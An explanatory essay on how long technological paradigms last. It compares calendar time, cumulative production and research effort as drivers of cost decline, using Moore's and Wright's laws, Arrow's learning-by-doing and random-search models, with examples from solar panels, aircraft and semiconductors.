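# Calendar Time, Cumulative Production or Research Effort: What Determines How Long a Technological Paradigm Lasts

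## What a technological paradigm is and how its age can be measured

A technological paradigm is a shared technical approach to a problem, which engineers improve many times before another approach replaces it. The internal combustion engine and semiconductor electronics are examples. Economists and historians use the idea to explain why the same basic device often gets cheaper and better for decades, until a different kind of device takes over. How long a paradigm lasts matters to anyone who invests in a technology or plans around it. Researchers disagree about whether to measure a paradigm's age by the years since it began, the number of units produced, or the amount of research that has gone into it.

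The economist Giovanni Dosi gave the idea its present form in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He defined a paradigm as a model and a pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected principles from the natural sciences and selected material technologies. He called the ordinary problem-solving that engineers do within that pattern a technological trajectory. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019), a history of IBM's attempt to build superconducting computers, reproduces the definition with Dosi's italics on "selected". The emphasis is apt because engineers inside a paradigm work on only some problems, with only some tools.

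Dosi borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who in 1962 described long periods of "normal science" under an accepted framework and rare revolutions that overturn it. The concept is still somewhat loosely defined, and Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, repeat an admission from 2008 that scholars do not yet "fully understand what technological paradigms are". Dosi and Nelson (2009) give a more concrete account in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, where a paradigm includes a body of practice, often a standard design, and an understanding that professionals in the field share, including a view of which problems deserve work. For instance, engineers worried a good deal about heat loss when electronics used glass valves, but solid-state components made heat loss less important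 and miniaturisation very important.

This looseness makes it harder to measure how long paradigms last. A paradigm's lifetime runs from its first practical use until it is exhausted or displaced, so its length depends on where one draws the paradigm's boundaries. Dosi and Nelson treat semiconductors as one paradigm. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (2010) lists vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits as three successive paradigms, which splits the semiconductor era in two. Neither choice is wrong, but a table of lifetimes that mixed them would be of little use.

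### One curve, two laws

Solar panels are a familiar example of a paradigm with a fairly clear boundary. *Learning curves*, a 2023 Our World in Data explainer by Max Roser, reports that panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed about 579,000 megawatts. The industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), puts the price at $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, with 3,178,000 megawatts shipped to date. Crystalline silicon still has about 98% of the market, so nearly all of today's panels belong to the same paradigm as the early ones.

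A graph of such figures is a performance curve. Farmer and Trancik introduced the term in *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector* to cover what other writers call learning curves, progress functions and experience curves. The vertical axis shows how good the technology is, usually as the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. The horizontal axis shows how far along the technology is, and there is disagreement about which quantity should measure this. This report calls the chosen quantity the clock.

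With calendar time on the horizontal axis, the standard formula is the generalised form of Moore's law:

cost = B exp(−mt)

Here t is the number of years since the start of the record, B is the cost at the start, m sets the speed of the decline, and exp(−mt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −mt. Under this formula, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, originally observed only that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Later writers extended the pattern to the costs of other technologies. For solar panels between 1976 and 2019, the two endpoints above give an m of about 0.13, or a fall of roughly 12% a year.

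With cumulative production on the axis, the formula is Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright, who published it in 1936 from data on the cost of building aeroplanes:

cost = B Z^(−w)

Z is cumulative production, the total number of units made up to that date, which economists also call experience. B is now the cost of the first unit, so its value differs from the B in Moore's law. The exponent w sets how steeply cost falls as production accumulates. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−w), whatever the starting level. If w is 0.3, then 2^(−0.3) is about 0.81, and cost falls by about 19% per doubling. Going from 100 units to 200 brings the same percentage saving as going from one million to two million, so each further saving of that size requires more additional output than the last.

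A value of 0.3 is close to the middle of the historical range. Farmer and Trancik reproduce an older survey of 108 cases in which the typical fall was near 20% per doubling, though individual cases ranged from a 45% fall to an 8% rise. Solar panels have done better. ITRPV calculates a fall of 26% per doubling for 1976 to 2025, or a w of about 0.43. Our World in Data gives 20%, an average over several studies, though the first and last points in its own data give about 24%.

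These are selling prices, which include a profit margin as well as the cost of production. The solar price fell very steeply in 2024, when manufacturers had too much capacity, and then rose by about a cent per watt in 2025 after China regulated the market. Neither change is evidence of a sudden gain or loss of technical knowledge. Such swings mostly average out over five decades, but over two or three years they can outweigh the effect of technical progress on prices.

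### Research effort as a third clock

Neither formula includes research. In its pure form, Moore's law makes progress inexorable. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) write in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that under the law, cost depends on time and not on things people control, such as research and development. Wright's law ties progress to something people do, but it would be odd if making panels lowered their cost when nobody was trying to improve anything. Farmer and Trancik write that economists generally treat cumulative output as an easily measured correlate of the real cause, accumulated know-how. Nagy and colleagues likewise describe it as a proxy for the effort people have invested.

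That suggests cumulative research effort as a more direct candidate. This is the total work people have done to improve the technology, counted in researchers, money or experiments. One can write a law for it in the same form as Wright's, with cumulative research effort in place of Z.

Few people plot costs this way, mainly because research is hard to count. Manufacturers and governments publish figures for units shipped, but work on improvement is spread across company laboratories, universities and suppliers' workshops, under many budget headings, and some of it is secret. Even the production figures take effort to find. Jessika Trancik told MIT News in 2013 that data for testing such laws are "hard to come by". Her team searched government reports and market studies for technologies with at least ten years of consistent records on cost and output, and ended with 62.

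The substitution is also reasonable, at least in ordinary times. A growing industry has more revenue to spend on research and more reason to spend it, since saving one cent per unit is worth more when there are more units. Production and research then rise together, and either measure gives the same curve. But Dosi and Nelson distinguish the research that specialists do "off-line", away from the factory floor, from what workers and users learn by making and operating the product, and they note that the importance of each varies widely between industries. A count of researchers would miss what people learn by making and operating the product, while a count of units would miss research that has not yet reached a product.

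### What ends a paradigm

Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe a trajectory as the progressive realisation of a paradigm's opportunities. If those opportunities are finite, a paradigm has headroom, which is the improvement still possible before it reaches a physical or economic limit. A paradigm ends by exhaustion when its headroom is used up, and by displacement when a better paradigm replaces it, however much headroom is left.

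Electric lighting is a clear example of displacement. Incandescent bulbs had improved steadily since Edison, but lamps built from light-emitting diodes (LEDs) overtook them. *Learning by doing* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) calls this a "total trend break" and notes that it depended on a new material, gallium nitride, which emits blue light that the lamp converts to white. Nobody could have predicted the date of that discovery from the number of light bulbs produced.

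The change from propellers to jets is less clear-cut, because the jet displaced the propeller while the propeller was still improving, but the search for an alternative began because engineers expected that improvement to end. De Liso and colleagues recount that between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s piston engines went from 350 to 3,500 horsepower and aircraft speeds doubled from 200 to 400 miles per hour. But aerodynamicists had worked out that propellers would stop working normally near the speed of sound, about twice the speed that aircraft could then reach, and engineers looked for an alternative before anything had failed. The historian Edward Constant called this situation a presumptive anomaly.

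Such expectations can also be badly wrong. In the 1970s physicists warned that semiconductors were close to a plateau, and IBM worked on superconducting circuits as a possible replacement from 1964 to 1983, but semiconductors went on improving for decades. De Liso and colleagues ask whether the threat from IBM spurred chip makers to work harder, as sailing ships are supposed to have improved once steamships appeared. Headroom is therefore much easier to define than to measure in advance, and a rival may prolong the paradigm it was meant to replace.

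What drives improvement within a paradigm is therefore a separate question from what determines when the paradigm ends. Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law includes an end, so even a law that fits the curve well does not describe the paradigm's whole life. Taken literally, both let cost fall towards zero for ever. By contrast, engineers who plot performance against effort over a paradigm's full course often draw an S-curve, which flattens at the top.

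Calculating a paradigm's lifetime from either law requires an assumption about headroom, or how far cost can fall. Suppose cost can fall to one hundredth of its starting level and no further. Under Moore's law with m at 0.13, the paradigm reaches its limit after about 35 years, whatever anybody does. Under Wright's law with w at 0.3, it takes about 22 doublings of cumulative production, which is 44 years if production doubles every two years and 22 years if it doubles annually. So for exhaustion, the answer to the first question does settle the second, given the headroom.

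When a rival displaces a paradigm, the date depends on when the rival first appears, how fast it improves and when it becomes the better buy. The rival may also have its own clock. Even if Wright's law described silicon panels perfectly, it would not be enough to predict when something else will replace them. The nearest candidate is the tandem cell, which adds a second light-absorbing layer on top of the silicon. ITRPV's contributors expect it to enter mass production around 2027. Whether it would be a new paradigm or an improvement to the old one again depends on where one draws the boundary.

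A break in a performance curve does not prove that a paradigm has ended, either. The price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well from 1909 to 1923. Ford then stopped trying to make the cheapest car and turned to larger, more comfortable ones. Its costs rose for most of the next four decades, as Farmer and Trancik show, even though the petrol car was thriving.

### When the clocks disagree

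For long stretches of history, it makes no difference whether a paradigm's age is measured in calendar time, cumulative production or research effort. Suppose cumulative production Z grows at a steady rate g, so that Z is proportional to exp(gt). Under Wright's law, cost is then proportional to exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. The same substitution works for research effort if it also grows at a steady rate. All three measures then fit the past equally well and give the same forecasts, which is a large part of why Nagy and colleagues found so little difference between the two laws when they tested them on 62 technologies.

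The forecasts differ when one of the quantities changes pace and the others do not. In a slump, factories stand half idle, so under Wright's law cost should fall more slowly than under Moore's law. In a crash programme, it should fall faster. Suppose that emergency orders had pushed cumulative solar production in two years to the level it would normally have reached in ten. Based on the figures for 1976 to 2019, cost would fall by about 23% over those two years under Moore's law and by about 73% under Wright's law. The forecast from a law based on research effort would depend on whether the orders paid for more engineers or only for extra shifts.

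AI systems that do research could multiply research effort within a few years, while production rose later or hardly at all. Suppose a paradigm's remaining headroom would take twenty years to use up at today's pace of research, and that pace rises tenfold. If progress depends on calendar time, the paradigm still has twenty years left. If it depends on research effort, the paradigm has two years, or longer if researchers duplicate work or some experiments can't be sped up. If it depends on cumulative production, the answer depends on how quickly factories produce more units. Some of the new researchers would presumably work on the successor, which could end the paradigm even sooner, before its headroom is used up.

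## The view that progress follows calendar time

The case for calendar time begins with the observation that technologies seem to improve steadily, though at very different rates. Benson's 2014 MIT doctoral thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, tracked 28 technologies and found that each improved exponentially at its own rate. Computer chips improved by about 36% a year, doubling in performance roughly every two years. The energy that a battery of a given weight can store rose by only about 3.4% a year, doubling about every twenty years. After comparing several measures of effort, Benson concluded that time was the fundamental variable, and that this counted against Wright's law.

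If he is right, a paradigm with room for a hundredfold improvement would last about 13 years at the rate chips improve and more than 130 years at the rate batteries improve. The end date would still be uncertain. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models progress in 53 technologies as a steady yearly trend plus random shocks whose effects do not automatically reverse in later years.

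According to this view, batteries improve with calendar time because most of the useful knowledge comes from outside the battery industry, and the physics of batteries limits how fast the industry can use it. The industry's own output and research would then matter much less than one might expect.

### Steady improvement without steady patenting

Fields where effort grew unevenly are best for separating the effects of time and effort. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, compared the two in 28 fields. They defined a field by its function and the body of knowledge it uses, so a field is close to a paradigm but often narrower. They measured effort by the number of patents, and for integrated circuits also by production and revenue.

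An exponential trend over time fitted the data well in all 28 fields, with an r² (the share of variation the fitted line accounts for) above 0.7. A power law linking performance to patents fitted very poorly in nine of them, with an r² below 0.5. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) reported that the patent formula gave poor estimates in fields where patenting had not grown exponentially, even though performance there still followed Moore's law. They concluded that Moore's law better describes a long series of different designs, and that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in one factory.

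This is fairly good evidence that progress follows calendar time, but the comparison is biased towards time because researchers know the date exactly, whereas a patent count is a rough measure of effort. It gives a trivial invention the same weight as a major one and misses whatever firms keep secret. These errors weaken the fit even if effort is the true cause. Anything that rises for decades can also easily reach an r² of 0.7 against the calendar. The nine poor fits are therefore strong evidence that progress doesn't follow patent counts, but weaker evidence that it doesn't follow research effort.

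Another test is whether fields with more patents improve faster. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared 28 fields that had between 154 and 149,491 patents each. The correlation between the number of patents and the rate of improvement was 0.33, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.085). With only 28 fields, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. By contrast, the average number of citations that a field's patents received in their first three years had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement. Benson and Magee accept that the result for effort could be weak because of how they measured it.

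A more basic problem with using this result against an effort clock is that an effort clock should also produce a weak correlation with the total number of patents. If cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative research, the yearly rate depends on how fast cumulative research grows, not on its size. A field with 100,000 patents should improve no faster than an otherwise similar field with 1,000 if both totals grow by 5% a year.

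### Why each field might have its own rate

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) propose a mechanism for these steady but different rates. In their model, inventors in all fields draw on one shared pool of working ideas. One such idea is using total internal reflection to keep light inside a fibre or between two surfaces, which is useful in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting.

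New ideas come from combining old ones. At each step, every idea gets on average one chance to combine with another, and each attempt uses two ideas, so there are half as many attempts as ideas. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool of ideas grows by 12.5% per step. Each success adds material for later combinations, so the growth is exponential, at a rate K equal to the natural logarithm of 1.125, or about 0.118 per step.

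Basnet and Magee then add a limit on how many combinations are possible. If each new idea can use any basic idea only once, ten basic ideas allow at most 1,023 combinations, and growth follows an S-curve. Science raises the limit by supplying new basic ideas, and better instruments in turn help science. In simulations that began with twenty basic ideas, growth stayed close to the theoretical rate. When they began with five and science added new ones slowly, the pool of ideas repeatedly stopped growing, and K averaged 0.039.

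Two properties of a field determine how much it gains from the pool:

field's yearly rate = K × A / d

The interaction parameter d is the average number of components that a change to one component affects, including the component itself. When d is high, an idea that improves one component often makes another worse, so engineers have to reject it. In the model, the number of ideas a field can use grows as the size of the pool of ideas raised to the power 1/d. If d is 3, the pool must grow eightfold for the number of usable ideas to double.

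The scaling parameter A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design, usually in size. Smaller transistors switch faster and more of them fit on a chip, so the computing done per second in a given volume rises with roughly the cube of the reduction in size, which gives an A of 3. For combustion engines, which work better when they are larger, A is at most about 1.

Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. The difference in A accounts for a factor of at least three, which leaves a factor of about two to be explained by interactions. This is plausible because engines carry a lot of power, so their designers have to match parts to one another and deal with side effects such as waste heat. Chips use very little power, so their designers can isolate components much more easily.

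In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the role of interactions by searching the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 fields for six words that often signal a conflict between components: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Relative to their length, aircraft patents used these words most and CT scanner patents used them least. Fields with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which corresponds to a little under a third of the variation in improvement rates.

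The word count is an indirect measure, and aircraft engineers have reasons to write about failure that have little to do with how many parts a change affects. Still, Basnet and Magee tried twenty random subsets of 14 fields, and the correlation remained positive in all of them. This supports the idea that a field's physical design influences how fast it progresses, but it does not show whether the same field would have progressed faster with twice as many engineers.

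### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Researchers have directly measured improvement rates for only a few dozen technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate rates for the rest. They divided nearly the whole US patent system into 1,757 fields and calculated how central each field's patents were in the patent citation network. They then estimated each field's yearly improvement rate from its centrality, using the relationship between the two in technologies whose progress others had measured.

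The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, with a mean of about 19%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports a similar range, 2% to 216%, from the later version of the study. The slowest field is mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, and the fastest is a category of software for exchanging information. More than 80% of fields improve by less than 25% a year, and nearly all the fields that improve faster than integrated circuits depend on software and algorithms.

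The number of patents in a field explained only about 2% of the variation in these rates. The centrality measure already adjusts for the size of a patent class, which partly explains the weak link, so the result supports the calendar view less than it seems to. The estimates also assign one rate to each field, so they are useful for comparing fields but can't test whether a field keeps the same rate when its research effort changes.

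### Schedules and waiting times

Some technologies also have more direct links to the calendar, and computer chips are the best-known example. The American Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a technology roadmap in the early 1990s, and industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined the effort. Until 2016 the roadmap set out the transistor sizes and other properties that chips should reach by given years, and the problems that engineers had to solve first.

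A shared schedule is valuable because no firm can make a new generation of chips alone. Each generation needs new light sources, chemicals, masks and inspection machines, mostly from different suppliers. A supplier that finishes two years early has no customers until the others catch up, and a late one delays everyone. Once firms agree on a date, they have a reason to be ready by then but little reason to finish sooner.

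But roadmaps keep progress on schedule largely by changing how much effort firms put in. When a step turns out to be harder than expected, firms hire more engineers to meet the date. If they can't solve the problem in time, the date slips, as it did when Intel's 10-nanometre process reached volume production about three years late. Moore also made his observation in 1965, decades before the industry had a roadmap, so the roadmap can't explain the early part of the trend.

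A better reason to expect a limit on speed is that some steps have to happen in sequence. Engineers often need results from one generation of a product before they can finish the next, and those results may depend on a new factory that takes years to build. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, however many doctors work on it.

Suppose each generation of a product takes one year to design and two years to build and test, and costs 30% less than the last. Cost then falls by about 11% a year. With ten times as many designers, design might take about five weeks, but the whole cycle would still take 2.1 years, and cost would fall by about 16% a year. Even instant design would increase that rate only slightly.

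Firms can shorten some of these waits by designing the next generation before the current factory opens, running several experiments at once, or putting solar panels in hot, humid chambers to simulate years outdoors. The minimum time can therefore fall as methods improve. At any given moment, though, extra researchers can't make a field advance faster than that minimum allows, and a shortage of researchers or money can easily slow it further.

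### Whether the calendar only records steady effort

The main objection to the calendar view is that a time trend explains nothing by itself. It may only reflect steady growth in effort, a point usually credited to Devendra Sahal. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than Moore's, so forecasting records don't show which view is right.

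Basnet and Magee's own model gives this objection some support. Because every idea gets a chance to combine at each step, the number of attempts has to grow with the pool of ideas. They acknowledge that without this growth in inventive effort, exponential progress would be "choked off". Suppose a pool starts with 1,000 ideas and the number of attempts stays at 500 per step, a quarter of them successful. After forty steps the pool contains 6,000 ideas and is growing by about 2% per step. If attempts had risen with the pool, it would contain about 111,000 ideas and still be growing by 12.5% per step. Basnet and Magee defend the assumption that attempts keep rising by pointing out that patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates have all grown roughly exponentially.

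The best reply is that this effort mostly takes place elsewhere. Benson and Magee compare outside knowledge to a rising sea that is equally available to every field, and report that about 90% of the patents a patent cites typically come from outside its own field. That share would be lower if fields were defined more broadly, but fields do depend on outside knowledge. Battery makers, for example, can use a better microscope or a new simulation method even if they spent nothing on developing it. In American war production in the 1940s, costs also fell over time by more than growing output explains.

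I find this reply persuasive against the idea that an industry's own research sets its pace.

The case for calendar time is much less persuasive against research effort in general, because outside knowledge also comes from research. On this reading, calendar time is a proxy for worldwide inventive effort, which no single industry can change very much, so doubling one industry's research budget would do little to speed its improvement. In Basnet and Magee's model, however, doubling the number of attempts in every field would raise the pool's growth from 12.5% to 25% per step and nearly double K, as long as science supplied enough new basic ideas.

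Rates of improvement have changed in at least one large group of technologies. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* re-examines six trends that earlier researchers had treated as exponential, and finds that the doubling times shrank in all of them. A fixed yearly rate cannot explain this, but accelerating growth in the knowledge that industries share could. Each industry also needs enough engineers of its own to adapt what others discover, so even rapid growth in shared knowledge would do little for a field in which hardly anyone was working.

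## The view that progress follows cumulative production

Supporters of the cumulative production view think people get better at making something mainly by making it, so an industry that expands faster also improves faster. This would give an industry more influence over its own costs than it would have if calendar time set the pace. The view originated in aircraft factories, and economists changed it considerably before it became a general theory.

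### Wright's aeroplanes

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. Mass-produced cars and the dream of a family aeroplane apparently inspired his 1936 study, according to Mishina in *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright plotted the cost of an aircraft, and components of that cost such as labour, against the aircraft's number in the production sequence, and the result looked like a straight line on logarithmic scales. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the labour needed for the Nth airframe was roughly proportional to N^(−1/3). Each doubling of cumulative production therefore reduced labour per aircraft by about 20%. If the tenth aircraft took 10,000 hours, the twentieth would take about 7,900 and the eightieth about 5,000.

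What the curve describes is somewhat ambiguous. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1967 thesis, treats it as the average labour per aircraft for all the aircraft built so far. In the long run, that average falls at the same percentage rate as the labour needed for the latest aircraft, but it is higher. With an exponent of one third, the latest aircraft takes about two thirds of the average, so a planner who used the average to budget for the next aircraft would allow about 50% too much labour.

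Wright had little data. Mishina reports that one series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. Wright put cumulative production on the horizontal axis partly for convenience, because factories built aircraft so slowly that monthly output was hard to measure. He never set out to compare it with time or the rate of output.

Wright proposed several causes. Workers became more proficient, and fewer design changes interrupted them. The factory could spread machine setup time over more aircraft. Better tools and standard procedures let it employ less skilled people. Not all of these are forms of learning. If tooling takes 10,000 hours, it adds 1,000 hours to each of ten aircraft but only 100 to each of a hundred, even if nobody has learned anything. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his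 result a learning curve.

Boeing's B-17 bomber shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Boeing's main Seattle plant needed about 143,000 hours of direct labour per airframe in September 1941 and about 15,000 in August 1944, while the basic design hardly changed. Mishina calculates that labour per airframe fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. General technological progress had little time to contribute in three years, which favours cumulative production over calendar time as the explanation. But when Boeing cut output in late 1944, labour per airframe rose to about 21,000 hours, even though cumulative output was still growing. Wright's law can't explain this rise, so the rate of output probably mattered too.

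### Arrow's machines

The economist Kenneth Arrow turned Wright's observation into a theory of economic growth. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, Arrow (1971) calls projections based on time "basically a confession of ignorance" and complains that they "are not policy variables". He wanted a cause of progress that people could influence.

Arrow, however, measured experience by cumulative gross investment rather than output. Cumulative gross investment is all the equipment ever built, including replacements for worn-out machines. Geanakoplos explains that Arrow had read widely in theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repetition. A factory that makes the same product on the same machines soon runs out of new problems, and new equipment supplies more of them.

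Arrow's model gives every machine a serial number in order of construction. Levhari (1971), in *Extensions of Arrow's "Learning by Doing"*, describes the labour needed to run a given machine as fixed, but later machines need less. If the requirement falls with the serial number to the power −1/3, the 8,000th machine needs half as much labour as the 1,000th. A firm that keeps the 1,000th machine for twenty years needs as much labour to run it at the end as at the start, however much it has produced. It has to buy a newer machine to benefit from what others have learned.

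One of Arrow's own examples fits his model badly. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, reproduces Arrow's account of the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for fifteen years. Its output per hour of work still rose by close to 2% a year, or about a third in total. This is good evidence that people learn from experience, but in Arrow's model the ironworks would not have improved without new investment. Groth adds that gains on a single production line tend to shrink and eventually stop. Practice probably brings real but limited savings, and long periods of improvement probably depend on new equipment.

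Solar manufacturing shows why the choice between cumulative output and cumulative investment matters. The industry still uses silicon, but transhumanist_atom_understander points out that it has used a succession of technologies for slicing the crystal into wafers. If firms ran their existing saws longer, cumulative output would grow faster but cumulative investment would not. Costs would then fall faster under Wright's law but not under Arrow's model. The reverse could happen if firms kept building better factories during a slump in sales. This is hard to test because few people, if any, collect figures for the total investment in making one product.

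### Why random search produces a power law

Neither Wright nor Arrow explained why cost should fall by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. John Muth proposed a mechanism in 1986, and *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) extended it to products with many interacting parts.

Muth's case has a single component, whose cost starts between 0 and 1. A designer repeatedly tries new versions, each with a random cost in the same range, and keeps a new version only if it is cheaper than the current one.

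When the current cost is 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, but only one in ten does at 0.1 and one in a hundred at 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average, because the new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the old one. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so the designer must roughly double the total number of attempts to halve the cost again. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and the exact average cost after *a* attempts is 1/(1 + *a*).

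A fall of 50% per doubling is much faster than the usual 20%. In the extended model, two properties of a product slow progress.

One factor is how strongly a technology's parts depend on each other, which d measures in both McNerney and colleagues' model and Basnet and Magee's. If a factory replaces its forklifts with a conveyor belt, for example, it may also have to change the floor layout and the packing stations. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a change to one component gives new random costs to all d components involved, and the designer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

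With two linked components, the pair of new costs is a random point in a square with sides of 1. The change succeeds only if the point lands in the corner triangle where the two costs add up to less than the current total, C. The triangle has an area of C²/2, so the chance of success is 2% when C is 0.2 and 0.5% when C is 0.1. Halving the cost therefore divides the chance of success by four, or by 2^d with d linked components.

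The other property is how hard it is to improve a single component, which McNerney and colleagues call γ (gamma). The chance that a random version costs less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. When γ is 1, all costs are equally likely, as in Muth's example. When γ is 2, cheap versions are rarer, and the chance of finding one that costs less than 0.1 is 1% instead of 10%.

Together, these two properties make the chance of success proportional to cost raised to the power γd. A typical success saves an amount proportional to the cost itself. Multiplying the chance by the saving gives the average fall in cost per attempt:

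dc/da = −K c^(γd + 1)

Here c is cost, a is the number of attempts, dc/da is the change in cost per attempt, and K is a constant that depends on the design. The solution is a curve that is flat at first and then approaches

cost ∝ a^(−1/(γd))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent therefore depends only on the product of γ and d.

| γd | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Growth in total attempts needed to halve cost |
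|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 6 | 11% | 64-fold |

A value of 3 reproduces Wright's result. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent, although a product with more components takes longer to leave the flat part of the curve.

In real products, some components are connected to more components than others are, and the one that is hardest to improve eventually determines how fast the whole product improves. Designers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest route is the one that disturbs the fewest components. In one simulated product with seven components, the easiest route to improving the hardest component disturbed four components, while every other component had a route that disturbed at most two. The hardest component came to account for most of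 the total cost, which stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. If engineers could redesign such a product so that improving this component disturbed only two components, then with γ at 1 the long-run fall in cost per doubling of attempts would rise from 16% to 29%.

This explains the shape of the curve better than its slope. McNerney and colleagues admit that γ is hard to measure independently, and if γ can be chosen freely, the model can match any exponent. They suggest comparing many technologies and assuming that differences in γ average out. Basnet and Magee's finding that fields with more conflicts between components tend to improve more slowly is consistent with the model. But they measured progress per year, which also depends on how quickly engineers make attempts.

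The power law also depends on each attempt being a new random draw, whereas engineers usually start from the current design and know something about why it works. If they could always find a 1% saving with the same probability, cost would fall by a constant percentage per attempt, and a steady flow of attempts would produce Moore's law. McNerney and colleagues accept that a more intelligent search could change their predictions.

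### Attempts as the underlying clock

The derivation uses the number of attempted improvements, not the number of units made or sold. McNerney and colleagues simplified an earlier model of production by setting output per attempt to one, so that each unit made corresponds to one attempted improvement. They treat cumulative production as only the most common proxy for effort, and list investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as alternatives. In their view, laboratory research would produce the same curve as learning on the factory floor if the research works by trial and error.

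One attempted change for every ten million solar cells would give the same slope as one for every cell, as long as the ratio stayed constant.

There are reasons to expect a fairly stable ratio. Workers practise on every unit, and engineers learn from the shop floor which steps are slow or produce defects. Research spending also tends to grow with output.

But the number of attempts per unit can change. An automated factory can follow one recipe a million times without trying anything new, and a laboratory can try thousands of versions before anyone sells the product. If attempts grow only with the square root of cumulative production, the exponent in Wright's law is half as large, and a product with γd = 3 gets 11% cheaper, instead of 21%, each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is therefore a good measure of progress only while the number of attempts per unit stays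 roughly constant.

In the model, as under Wright's law, costs can always fall further, but further reductions eventually take an enormous number of attempts. With γd at 3, reducing cost to a hundredth of its starting level takes about a million times as many attempts as reducing it by a fifth. A paradigm would presumably end when firms stopped trying because the next saving was worth less than the cost of searching for it.

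### Why the view attracts policymakers

If production drives costs down, governments can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer write that supporters of large public programmes often argue that producing more of a technology will "push it down its learning curve" until the industry can compete.

Suppose an industry has made a million units of a new product, the next one costs $100, and an established rival costs $50. If cost falls with cumulative production to the power −1/3, the new product matches its rival's cost after cumulative production has grown eightfold. The seven million units made by then cost about $100 million more than the same number of units from the rival. The following 56 million units cost about $1 billion less. If cost instead depended only on the date, the early purchases would not lower later costs, and it would be cheaper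 to wait.

The calculation is very sensitive to the exponent. If it is 1/6 instead of 1/3, the new product needs another 63 million units to catch up, and the extra cost rises to about $570 million. Lower prices also increase sales, so a curve fitted to past data may overstate how much extra purchases would reduce costs.

It also matters whether a firm's experience benefits its competitors. In Arrow's model, knowledge spreads quickly between firms, so a firm that expands helps its competitors as well as itself, but has no reason to count their gains when it decides how much to invest. Groth notes that this may justify government support. Managers have often assumed instead that experience stays inside the firm that gains it. BCG's *The Experience Curve*, the consulting firm's account of how it developed the idea, describes a client that kept cutting costs but remained a marginal competitor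 because larger rivals were further down the curve. If the managers are right, firms have their own reason to accept early losses, and the case for public money is weaker.

### Many designs and many factories

Lafond and colleagues note that Wright's claim concerned a given model of aircraft in a given plant, whereas industry-wide curves cover many plants and designs. transhumanist_atom_understander objects that the solar curve isn't a record of old factories with very experienced workers, because the industry kept building new ones. Magee and colleagues had a similar doubt about using experience curves for a long series of designs. Wright also thought that labour fell partly because the design changed less often, whereas solar panels became cheaper through decades of changes to designs and equipment.

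Supporters of this view reply that different processes can produce the same kind of curve. Arrow's model explains how an industry can improve by building new factories, and the search model applies equally to a worker's movements and a new wafer saw. BCG also found some evidence inside a single factory, where the costs of parts for colour and monochrome televisions fell at very different rates, although the same people made both at the same time with the same processes. Cumulative production would explain the difference if colour parts were newer, so that each year's output added more to their cumulative total. But a supporter of calendar time could say that each kind of part had its own yearly rate.

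The reply works only if experience with one design also helps with the next. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, finds that only some of this experience carries over, and that experience also fades over time. This contradicts the usual interpretation of Wright's law, in which, as Nagy and colleagues put it, "knowledge accumulates without loss".

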